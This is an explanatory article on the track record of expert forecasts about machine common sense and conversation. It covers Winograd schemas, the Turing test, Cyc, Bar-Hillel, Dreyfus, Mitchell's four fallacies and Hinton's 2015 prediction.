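# How well experts have forecast machine common sense and conversation

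## What common sense, conversation and a forecast mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people. Since 1950, AI researchers have forecast when a machine would have common sense and hold a conversation. Sceptics, many of them from inside the field, have replied that the favoured method of the day would never produce such a machine. Machines have changed enough since 1950 that many of these claims can now be checked.

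*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the field's history as a cycle of "AI springs", when a promising method attracts money and confident forecasts, and "AI winters", when progress stalls and the funding dries up. In the 1960s the hopes rested on programs that reasoned by logic over symbols, and in the early 1980s on expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems tended to fail in situations that the rules did not cover. Mitchell's explanation is that the specialists relied on everyday knowledge without noticing it, so nobody put it into the programs. Since about 2010 the leading method has been deep learning, which trains neural networks (many layers of simple computing units) on large amounts of data.

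### Common sense

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly all adults share, together with the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it. The emphasis on conclusions goes back to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". His 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense* proposed the advice taker, a program that would work out what followed from facts its users gave it in a formal language. By his definition, a program has common sense if it "automatically" draws a "sufficiently wide" range of immediate conclusions from what people tell it and from what it already knows.

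A program that stored a whole encyclopaedia but drew no conclusions from it would fail McCarthy's definition. But the definition doesn't specify how wide "sufficiently wide" is, so two people could watch the same program and disagree about whether it qualified. In *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy wrote that thirty years of research had still not produced "any good picture" of the knowledge and reasoning involved in common sense.

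In *Common Sense Knowledge*, an essay from 1984, McCarthy separated this knowledge into parts, using as his example MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. He thought the most important part was temporal knowledge, which covers how situations change as a result of events. MYCIN could recommend a treatment, but it could not estimate when the patient might go home or what might happen if the doctor gave penicillin. Overlapping events are even harder to handle. For example, an antibiotic may be killing the cholera bacteria while the patient is dying from loss of fluid. McCarthy considered how to represent such cases a major unsolved problem.

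Physical common sense concerns objects, materials and space. If a speaker knocks a glass of water off the podium, everyone in the room almost immediately expects broken glass and a puddle, without solving the equations of fluid flow. People a few rows back do not expect to get wet. Social common sense concerns what other people know, believe, want and intend. McCarthy suggested that a more advanced version of the medical program MYCIN might need to know that a patient will refuse a bad-tasting medicine until someone convinces him he needs it.

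*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) divides common sense in much the same way. It sketched a research effort for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and lists intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the common facts that an average adult knows. Gunning adds that people hardly ever state this knowledge because it seems obvious. That makes it hard to write down by hand and raises the question of how much of it a machine could find in text.

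The line between common sense and book learning is blurred. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the definitions in earlier research and distinguished common sense from what it calls referenced knowledge, which people look up or learn at school. It found that the most useful signs of common sense are that people can acquire the knowledge through their own experience and that it rests only on mutual belief. It is common sense that mountains are high, but not that electrons are lighter than certain other particles, however many physicists find that obvious.

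### One Winograd schema

Researchers needed a way to test for all this, and for some years the favourite was the Winograd schema: a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that everyday knowledge resolves, paired with a near-twin that has the opposite answer. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in his work on language in 1972. Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, turned the idea into a test in 2011. His best-known example begins like this:

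"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large."

The machine has to say which of the two objects "it" refers to.

The answer is the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase, although the grammar and every other word stay the same. A reader gets both right by knowing that one thing won't fit inside another if the first is too big or the second too small.

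Each sentence has a twin to block shortcuts. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would pick the suitcase both times and be right only once. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the test's designers planned to draw one sentence from each pair at random, which holds such a program to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100 percent. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could settle. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast" is unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in ordinary text.

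### Conversation and the Turing test

Mitchell gives conversation as an example of something that people do without much thought but that is among the hardest things for machines. It is hard partly because it depends on common sense. Gunning's example is the remark "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". A listener understands that the speaker was flying, although the sentence could grammatically mean that the canyon was.

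"Holding a conversation" can mean several things that differ greatly in difficulty. A fluent reply is a single answer that is grammatical and fits the message before it. A coherent long exchange requires the machine to keep track of what both sides have said over many turns, avoid contradicting itself and repair misunderstandings. Whether a machine passes for a person depends on what a judge believes.

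A machine can manage one of these without the others. Eugene Goostman was a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and gaps in knowledge. Some people hailed it as having passed the Turing test, but Kocijan and colleagues call it "clearly non-intelligent". A program could also follow a discussion faultlessly for an hour and still not pass for a person, if its replies state that it is a program.

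The Turing test is the standard test of whether a machine can pass as human in conversation. Alan Turing, a British mathematician, proposed it in 1950 and called it the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then decides which is which. The messages are typed so that voice and appearance don't influence the decision. The person tries to help the judge, and the machine's task is to mislead the judge. In a simpler version, the judge chats with one partner at a time and says whether it was human.

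A forecast that a machine will "pass the Turing test" is vague unless the forecaster says how long the conversation lasts, who the judges are and how many of them the machine must fool. Five minutes of small talk with a member of the public is a much easier test than two hours with an expert who knows where chatbots tend to make mistakes.

### Language models and scaling

Most of the recent argument concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Such a network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training it receives a stretch of text, say "She dropped the glass and it", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the word that actually came next was "broke", the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that "broke" would get a slightly higher probability.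 Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. Usually they then train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a passage.

A language model that comes to predict "broke" in the right places, without being told that glass is brittle, has learned something from the text. Much of the dispute between optimists and sceptics is about what it has learned.

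Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power, without a new kind of mechanism. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) found that, across six families of models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 8.6 percentage points on their measure of common sense. The size of the effect is rather uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.4 to 13.4 points. They also note that the amount and quality of the training data matter, which may be why models of similar size scored very differently.

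The models that come up most often in the forecasts are OpenAI's. GPT-2 appeared in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with much the same design but 175 billion parameters, which made it a prominent public demonstration of scaling. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave users a simple chat window for talking to a descendant of GPT-3 with extra training for dialogue. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

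### What makes something a forecast

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count any statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false, so their definition covers more than predicted dates.

A dated forecast is a claim that something will happen by a stated time. For example, Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His forecast could be checked in 1980, when machines still could not do this.

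An impossibility claim is a forecast that a given method will never achieve something. Armstrong and colleagues cite the view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. One clear success without such an advance would refute this view, but continued failure can't fully prove it because a success might still come later. A fair comparison between sceptics who make such claims and optimists who name dates has to account for their different risks of being proved wrong.

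A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will follow if something else happens first. One example from the same paper is that if somebody built a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy, it would cause mass unemployment. The forecast is neither right nor wrong until somebody builds such an AI.

Each of these needs a resolution criterion, which is the rule that decides whether the forecast came true. Ideally the forecaster sets it in advance. "Computers will understand language by 2020" has no such rule, but "By the end of 2020 a program will answer 90 percent of this list of Winograd schemas correctly" can be checked without expert judgment. If the forecaster left the rule vague, a later reader has to supply it, and may be tempted to make an opponent's claim more sweeping than it was and a friend's more modest. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable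 interpretation that evidence could contradict.

Careful forecasters also say how unsure they are. A forecaster's median year is the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median year is 2045 thinks there is an even chance the event will come later, so its absence in 2046 would not show that the forecast was bad. Surveys usually report the middle answer among many respondents, so the result is a median of medians. Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the middle answer gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some year between 2040 and 2060, though respondents disagreed widely in both directions.

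A 90% interval is a range of dates, such as 2030 to 2100, that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true date. One miss is little evidence that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow, but if only fifty out of a hundred contain the true date, they were far too narrow.

### No agreed test

It is hard to set a resolution criterion for forecasts about machine common sense, because benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) named for common sense don't always test it. Do and colleagues sorted a sample of questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0, a widely used benchmark, and judged that about 56 percent, give or take 10 points, called for referenced knowledge instead. In an older benchmark, CommonsenseQA, the figure was about 27 percent. The language models they tested scored 4 to 7 points lower on the questions that did require common sense, so a model's overall score could overstate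 its common sense.

People disagree about what is obvious. Nguyen and colleagues used ratings of 4,407 everyday statements by 2,046 people, who said whether they agreed with each statement they rated and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed, so any single correct answer would make at least nine of them wrong. Nguyen and colleagues instead scored each person and each model on how often they sided with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view. Of the 35 language models tested, 25 scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5 percent of people. The 35 models did not include any of the leading systems of late 2026.

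Suppose someone had forecast in 2015 that machines would have common sense by 2020. If the test is Winograd schemas, the forecast was right, because several systems had scored above 90 percent by 2019. Kocijan and colleagues would still call it wrong, because they concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. Their group includes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, but also Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas and had little to gain from declaring his own test inadequate. If the test is agreement with ordinary people, the answer even in 2025 depends on whether "machines" means the best model or a typical one.

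## Early forecasts by Turing, Minsky and Lenat, and their critics

Most of the first AI researchers thought that intelligence consisted of handling symbols according to rules. A symbol stands for something, such as a box or the relation "larger than". A rule permits a conclusion, for example that if one thing is inside another, the outer one is larger. They believed that a program with enough facts and rules could work out things that nobody had told it, and that common sense was a very large stock of both. They expected such a program to understand language too, because it could use relevant facts about the world to work out which meaning of a sentence made sense.

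The early forecasters had good reasons for their optimism. A digital computer can carry out any procedure that can be described exactly, so the open question was whether anyone could describe thinking exactly. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Armstrong and colleagues find the organisers' confidence wrong but understandable. Computers were already doing mathematics that only skilled people could do, and nobody had strong grounds for thinking that English sentences would be much harder. Twenty years later, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further, claiming that a symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Mitchell). If they were right, the remaining work was largely to write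 the knowledge down.

### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950) made the oldest of the well-known forecasts, and one of the most precise. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* predicted that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to do well at the imitation game. After five minutes of questions, "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine. The machine therefore had to fool the interrogator in at least three games out of ten, while an interrogator who guessed would be wrong in about five.

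The storage figure is in binary digits and equals about 125 megabytes. Estimates for the human brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that most of the brain's capacity held visual memories. His figure was roughly six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer he used, which held about 165,000 digits. He didn't think machines needed to be any faster, and he saw programming as the hard part. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate could just about finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded.

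Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming something like the mind of a child and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He didn't commit to whether the machine should start almost blank or with a complete system of logic, so he belongs only partly to the symbolic camp. He also foresaw that the machine's teacher would often not know what was going on inside it, which is true of the people who train neural networks today.

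No program met Turing's standard until language models did in the 2020s, more than twenty years after his forecast date of 2000. The models are also much bigger than he expected. Even at one binary digit each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 175 times the billion binary digits of storage he predicted.

Turing made a second forecast in a BBC discussion in January 1952, when he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance in a test with no questions barred, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century. That seems too strong, since the 1950 paper explicitly gives that date. The two forecasts are consistent if they concern different tests. Turing would then have expected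 a machine to pass an easy test, with an average judge and five minutes of questioning, by about 2000, and a hard one in 2052 or later. If a machine passes the hard test before 2052, his forecast for that test will have been too pessimistic, although his forecast for the easy one was too optimistic.

### Minsky's generation

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original sources of many early forecasts. Minsky was firmer in 1967, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

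If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's forecast should have come true between 1992 and 1997, and on any reasonable reading it did not. Minsky had become less optimistic well before then. In 1984 Fortune magazine reported his view that the expert systems then in fashion relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques, and that significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs.

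Minsky's best-known quotation is less reliable than his 1967 forecast, which is in his own book. In November 1970 Life magazine quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to take the denial seriously. The reporter misspelt the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A researcher he visited said the article described things the reporter could not have seen, because the laboratory was changing computers and never gave him a demonstration. None of this proves what Minsky did or didn't say, but the 1970 forecast shouldn't carry much weight in his record.

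Other quotations from the period also look different in context. When Simon made his forecast for 1980, he also said that people would keep their greatest advantage in areas that included some face-to-face services. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made both optimistic and cautious statements in 1961. Mitchell quotes him that year expecting something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes him from a panel the same year, suggesting that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any that existed. The computer he described resembles a neural network, because groups of components would do the work together and no single part would have a job that was easy to describe.

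### Cyc

Douglas Lenat told Wired's *CYC-O* (1994) that in about 1983, when he was a computer scientist at Stanford, he had noticed almost every branch of AI "hitting the same brick wall", the lack of common sense. In 1984 he moved to a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. HSE's *Machines with Common Sense* gives his slogan as "Intelligence is ten million rules".

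Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that after eleven years and about 100 person-years of work, the staff had entered roughly a million rules and facts about 100,000 concepts. One was that you have to be awake to eat. Another was that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

The staff wrote each entry in a formal language based on logic. An early version was too simple to express some statements well, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, or statements about what somebody believes. Exceptions were a bigger difficulty. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. So the staff assigned each entry to one or more contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or a supermarket, and Cyc treated the entry as true there unless there was evidence against it. When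 entries conflicted, the program compared the arguments on each side. Lenat had tried giving every entry a numerical certainty, but he stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with a million hand-written rules, after which Cyc would gather the rest by reading and by machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. He thought that programs couldn't begin by learning from text, because they needed common sense to understand what they read and could get common sense only by reading. For example, to tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a program must already know something about police and demonstrators. Only then can it learn anything from the sentence. Learning in general, he argued, happens at the edge of what one already knows.

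In the 1995 article, Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success". A magazine profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* put his estimate of the chance at between 10 and 20 percent. Both statements date from years after the project began, so they may make him look more cautious than he was in 1984. By 1995 he was more confident, writing that Cyc was moving towards the point where it could support learning and language understanding, and that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high".

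In 2016, at least a decade after those ten years had ended, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was selling Cyc's abilities to businesses. Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic on a system meant to find patients for a study from a doctor's typed description and give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. This is a practical use, and explaining choices step by step is a real strength of the symbolic method. But the project required new medical entries in Cyc's knowledge base, so Cyc was still far from being a program that educates itself by reading.

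By the end Cyc held about 30 million assertions and had taken some 2,000 person-years and $200 million, according to Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*. That is three times the number in Lenat's slogan, but the breakthrough he kept predicting never came. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", as quoted in *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, is gentler and places it somewhere between success and failure, partly because the company was still in business after 40 years. That may be a fair judgment of the business, but the forecast failed, because the learning didn't start even after the staff had supplied far more than the million rules that were supposed to start it.

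### The box in the pen

Twenty-four years before Cyc, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had dismissed the whole idea of giving a machine such a store of knowledge. Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation, where sponsors were paying for programs that would translate as well as a person with no human help. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, set out to show that they would not get them. His example was a short story. Little John was looking for his toy box, he finally found it, the box was in the pen, and John was very happy. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. The argument goes like this:

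1. A translator has to settle which meaning is intended, because other languages will generally have different words for the two.
2. The surrounding words do not settle it. Bar-Hillel asked readers to compare "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The words are the same, but the meaning of "pen" changes.
3. Readers settle it by knowing how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen and doesn't fit in a writing pen.
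4. A computer does not have this knowledge, and no dictionary or program supplies it.
5. Nobody could supply it either, because the next sentence would turn on some other fact, and the machine would end up needing a "universal encyclopedia".
6. Such sentences may be rare in scientific texts, but as long as some occur, a translation as good as a qualified translator's will need a person to correct it.

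Bar-Hillel's argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which his colleagues attacked at once by asking why the knowledge couldn't be put into the machine. He replied that the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who sees eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them. He granted that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but said that nobody had made a serious proposal for how it would determine when to make them. He also warned against taking partial success as a sign that the problem was nearly solved. He said the last 20 percent of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent would stay out of reach.

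His argument persuaded people in the field. Oettinger (1963), writing on the same problem, agreed with its main outlines and thought it too well known to repeat. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Bar-Hillel's forecast was excellent for the programs of the day and for decades afterwards. Even Lenat, who used the pen example himself, disagreed only with the fifth premise. He thought the task would be trivial for a person who knew a few things about boxes and pens.

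But Bar-Hillel also wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant in the story. That claim, which covered all possible machines, has proved wrong. The Winograd schema about the trophy and the suitcase poses the same puzzle about sizes, and by 2019 learned systems could handle most such schemas. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

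Learned systems got around the fifth premise without anyone writing the encyclopedia. Training on huge amounts of text gave them enough information about boxes, pens and much else to pick the right meaning most of the time. Lenat had ruled this out too, writing in 1995 that statistics "do not resolve such questions". Both men were right that the words around "pen" are not enough on their own, but they did not anticipate what a program could extract from billions of words elsewhere.

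Whether the sixth premise still holds depends on the standard for needing an editor. If one wrong word in a long document is enough, the premise may hold for a long time, but many human translators also need an editor by that standard.

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader attack in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a pattern in AI research of early success, then grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He thought this happened because people and symbolic programs work in very different ways. He argued that people recognise objects unconsciously and use context to cope with ambiguous language, without consulting a list of rules.

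Turing had already given an example of the trouble with rules. A driver whose rule is to stop at a red light and go at a green one won't know what to do if a fault makes both appear together. It may be safest to stop, but stopping could cause a further difficulty that would need another rule. Cyc's staff tried to handle cases like this with contexts and exceptions, and they were still adding entries decades later.

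Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover everything a person should do, but he denied that this was evidence against machine intelligence. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can know and follow, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, which describe how the body works whether or not the person knows them. A machine could obey exact laws of behaviour without anyone having written rules of conduct for it. In a neural network, for example, the computer does exact arithmetic at every step, but no programmer has entered a rule about playpens or faulty traffic lights.

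Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics of Dreyfus's 1965 report but found it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", although he admits that he could not read it without knowing what came later. Armstrong and colleagues also credit Dreyfus with foreseeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that ambiguity and context would be major obstacles. They fault him for writing that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, and for concluding that the long-run hope lay with non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and produce at least an understandable translation of most passages.

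The two assessments differ mainly over what Dreyfus meant by a "digital computer". Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus usually meant one running hand-written symbolic rules, and that other passages in the report make this clear. Armstrong and colleagues judge his conclusion as worded, which covers any digital computer. The forecast has held for sixty years on Muehlhauser's reading, since nobody has produced a program with general common sense by writing rules. It was wrong on the broader reading, because neural networks run on ordinary digital hardware. Dreyfus's argument against hand-written rules was much stronger than his argument against digital computers, but his wording let readers confuse the two.

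### Mitchell's four fallacies

Dreyfus later complained of the "first-step fallacy", Bar-Hillel's term for the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuous path to real intelligence. His brother compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In 2021, Mitchell listed it first among four fallacies she used to explain why AI researchers keep expecting too much.

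Mitchell's argument explains the early forecasts well. Some researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program that had mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought, but chess programs turned out to be good only at chess. One of her own examples, a description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", is less convincing now. GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, could converse, translate and write computer programs. People still dispute whether GPT-4 has general intelligence, but its abilities are far broader than a chess program's.

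The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. This fits the Dartmouth group but not Lenat, who started from the idea that obvious things were the hardest to give a machine and still expected too much of Cyc. Her account was also a poor guide to what came next. She listed conversation, along with walking down a crowded pavement, among the hardest challenges, but machines soon learned to converse. This may be because people have written down an enormous amount of conversation but very little about how to avoid bumping into strangers.

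The third fallacy is to name a program or a test after the ability one hopes the program has or the test measures. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had warned in 1976 that a programmer who labels part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead himself most of all. Mitchell applied the warning to benchmarks, and this part of her case has held up best. In 2024, researchers found that many questions in CommonsenseQA call for looked-up knowledge instead of common sense, as she would have predicted. A score on a misnamed test is weak evidence either way, so the misleading name doesn't show that the ability is missing.

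The fourth fallacy she describes is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body. Systems with no body have since become fluent in conversation, and the best model in the 2025 study of everyday statements outscored most people, which is evidence that such abilities don't need a body. The study used only written statements, so it provides little evidence about physical tasks such as pouring water or carrying a tray.

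Mitchell opened her paper by listing "conversational companions" among the technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. That was accurate in mid-2021. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. This did not refute her, because she had not called companions impossible or given a date, and she had left open whether bigger networks and more data might be enough for understanding. But anyone who relied on the paper to predict the next two years would have been badly surprised. She also thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue, and by late 2026 no winter had come.

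Mitchell made a more definite claim about common sense. She wrote that nobody yet knew how to capture it in a machine, and that doing so would require giving machines the basic knowledge that infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other people. Developers of language models did not build that knowledge in by hand. If their models have common sense, either the models learned equivalent knowledge from their training data or Mitchell was wrong about what common sense requires.

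## Hinton's 2015 forecast that learning from data would bring common sense

Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2015 that machines would soon learn common sense from data, six years before Mitchell wrote that nobody knew how to capture it in a machine. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, when most AI researchers rejected them. In 2012 a network he built with two of his students won a contest to recognise objects in photographs, with an error rate little more than half that of its best competitor. Google hired him the next year.

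### What Hinton said and what the reporter wrote

Hinton's forecast appeared in a Guardian interview on 21 May 2015. *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* opens with the prediction that computers would develop common sense "within a decade" and that people could count them among their friends not long afterwards. It adds that Google was "on the brink" of producing programs that could reason logically, converse naturally and even flirt.

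Both phrases are the reporter's summary of Hinton, so the ten-year deadline is second-hand. The article does quote him as saying "Basically, they'll have common sense", but the quotation gives no date. Before that, it paraphrases him as seeing a plausible path from the software of 2015 to a version with "something approaching" a human capacity for reasoning.

Other outlets changed the forecast when they repeated it. Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015) put the reporter's "on the brink" sentence in quotation marks, as if Hinton had spoken it. Digital Trends shortened the decade to "the next few years". The Guardian's own summary line was weaker than its article, saying only that the work "could lead to" common sense within a decade. Scapin (2015) copied that line onto an education blog in *Google a step closer to developing machines with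 human-like intelligence*.

The verdict depends on which version of the forecast is judged. The "next few years" version had failed by about 2018, while a claim that something "could" happen is nearly impossible to refute. The fairest version to judge is probably the article's opening, which sets a deadline of May 2025, though the reporter may have rounded Hinton's forecast or made it more definite.

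### From words to thought vectors

Hinton's reasoning started with single words. A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Training sets these numbers in the same way as the network's other parameters. In a 2008 email, Hinton described giving each word 100 numbers, chosen so that the vectors of the preceding words predicted the vector of the next one well. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the examples of Tuesday and Wednesday, and of Sweden and Norway.

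The differences between vectors can carry meaning too. Hinton told The Guardian that if you take the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France and add the one for Italy, you get Rome. An invented example with three numbers per word shows how that can happen:

| Word | City | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| France | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Italy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
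| Rome | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Paris − France + Italy = (0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1, 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.1, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9) = (0.9, 0.0, 0.9)

The result is about 0.14 from Rome in straight-line distance, compared with 0.81 from Italy and 1.13 from Paris. Subtracting France removes most of what is French about Paris and leaves something like "city". Adding Italy then gives a point close to Rome. In a real network the columns have no labels, and a feature such as "capital city" may be spread over many numbers. The network learns that Rome is to Italy as Paris is to France, a fact Lenat's staff would have had to type in, as a by-product of learning how people use the words.

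The next step was to represent a whole sentence in the same way. In the translation systems of the time, a network called the encoder read an English sentence one word at a time and updated a single vector after each word. The final vector was supposed to hold the meaning of the sentence, and Hinton called it a thought vector. In Google's 2014 translation network, it consisted of 8,000 numbers.

A second network, the decoder, started from the thought vector and gave a probability to every possible first word of a French translation. The program picked a word, fed it back in to get probabilities for the second word, and continued until it picked a full stop. Without being given any grammar, it learned by comparing its probabilities with human translations and adjusting both networks to make those translations more likely.

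In a 2015 talk at the Royal Society in London, Hinton said that a program could convert every sentence of a document into a vector and then use the sequence of vectors to model "natural reasoning", according to BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019). He thought a network might learn which thoughts tend to follow others, just as it can learn which words do. For example, someone who reads that a glass fell off a table expects to read next that it broke, and a network trained on enough documents might learn to predict the same.

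Hinton also took the success in translation as evidence against symbolic AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides from about 2017, he called translation a perfect problem for symbolic AI because sentences are strings of symbols and linguists already know many of the rules. If a network without rules could compete even at translation, thinking might not need symbolic rules. LeCun and colleagues drew a similar but more cautious conclusion, writing that the results raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires anything like symbolic expressions and rules of inference.

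The weak point in Hinton's forecast was the step from translation to reasoning. A program can translate "The glass fell off the table" into French without being able to infer that the glass may have broken. Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen partly supports Hinton, since a network that translates such sentences well must have learned something about sizes. But such sentences may be rare, so a network could translate well on average with very little knowledge of this kind.

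There was little direct evidence in 2015 either. LeCun and colleagues cite a network that read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and correctly answered questions such as where Frodo was now. A month after the interview, Press and Appearances' *Google's new AI can answer dumb IT questions* (2015) said the company's latest conversational program "could one day lead to a wise personal assistant", which suggests that Google was not close to achieving natural conversation.

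### The review in Nature

Hinton wrote the review with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the other best-known advocates of deep learning. It appeared in Nature on 28 May 2015, a week after the interview. The journal had accepted the text on 1 May, so it shows what Hinton was willing to publish shortly before he spoke to the newspaper.

"Deep learning", the 2015 paper Hinton wrote with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, gives no date for common sense, but it explains what they thought common sense consisted of. McCarthy had defined it as deducing consequences from known facts. "Deep learning" instead describes fast, "intuitive" inference, in which many simultaneous analogies each make a conclusion a little more plausible. A network that completes analogies has barely started on common sense by McCarthy's definition, but it already has the main ingredient if LeCun and colleagues were right. This helps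 explain why ten years could seem long enough to Hinton.

The review also makes several forecasts about the future of the field:

- Deep learning would have a large impact on language understanding "over the next few years".
- Systems that read sentences or documents would become much better once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time.
- Unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the training examples, would become far more important in the longer term.
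- Major progress would eventually come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, and this would take "new paradigms".

Hinton's forecast about language soon held up well. He had already made a narrower version of it in November 2014, when he said in a Reddit question session that he was fairly confident pairs of encoders and decoders would take over translation within a few years (summarised in KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA*, 2014). In November 2016 Google moved much of Translate's traffic to neural networks. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) reports that the switch improved Translate overnight about as much as the old system had improved over its entire existence.

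Lewis-Kraus gives an example from a Japanese professor, who translated a passage by Hemingway into Japanese and had Google translate it back. A day before the switch, the last sentence began "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude". Afterwards it read "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude", and the only sign of machine translation was a missing "the".

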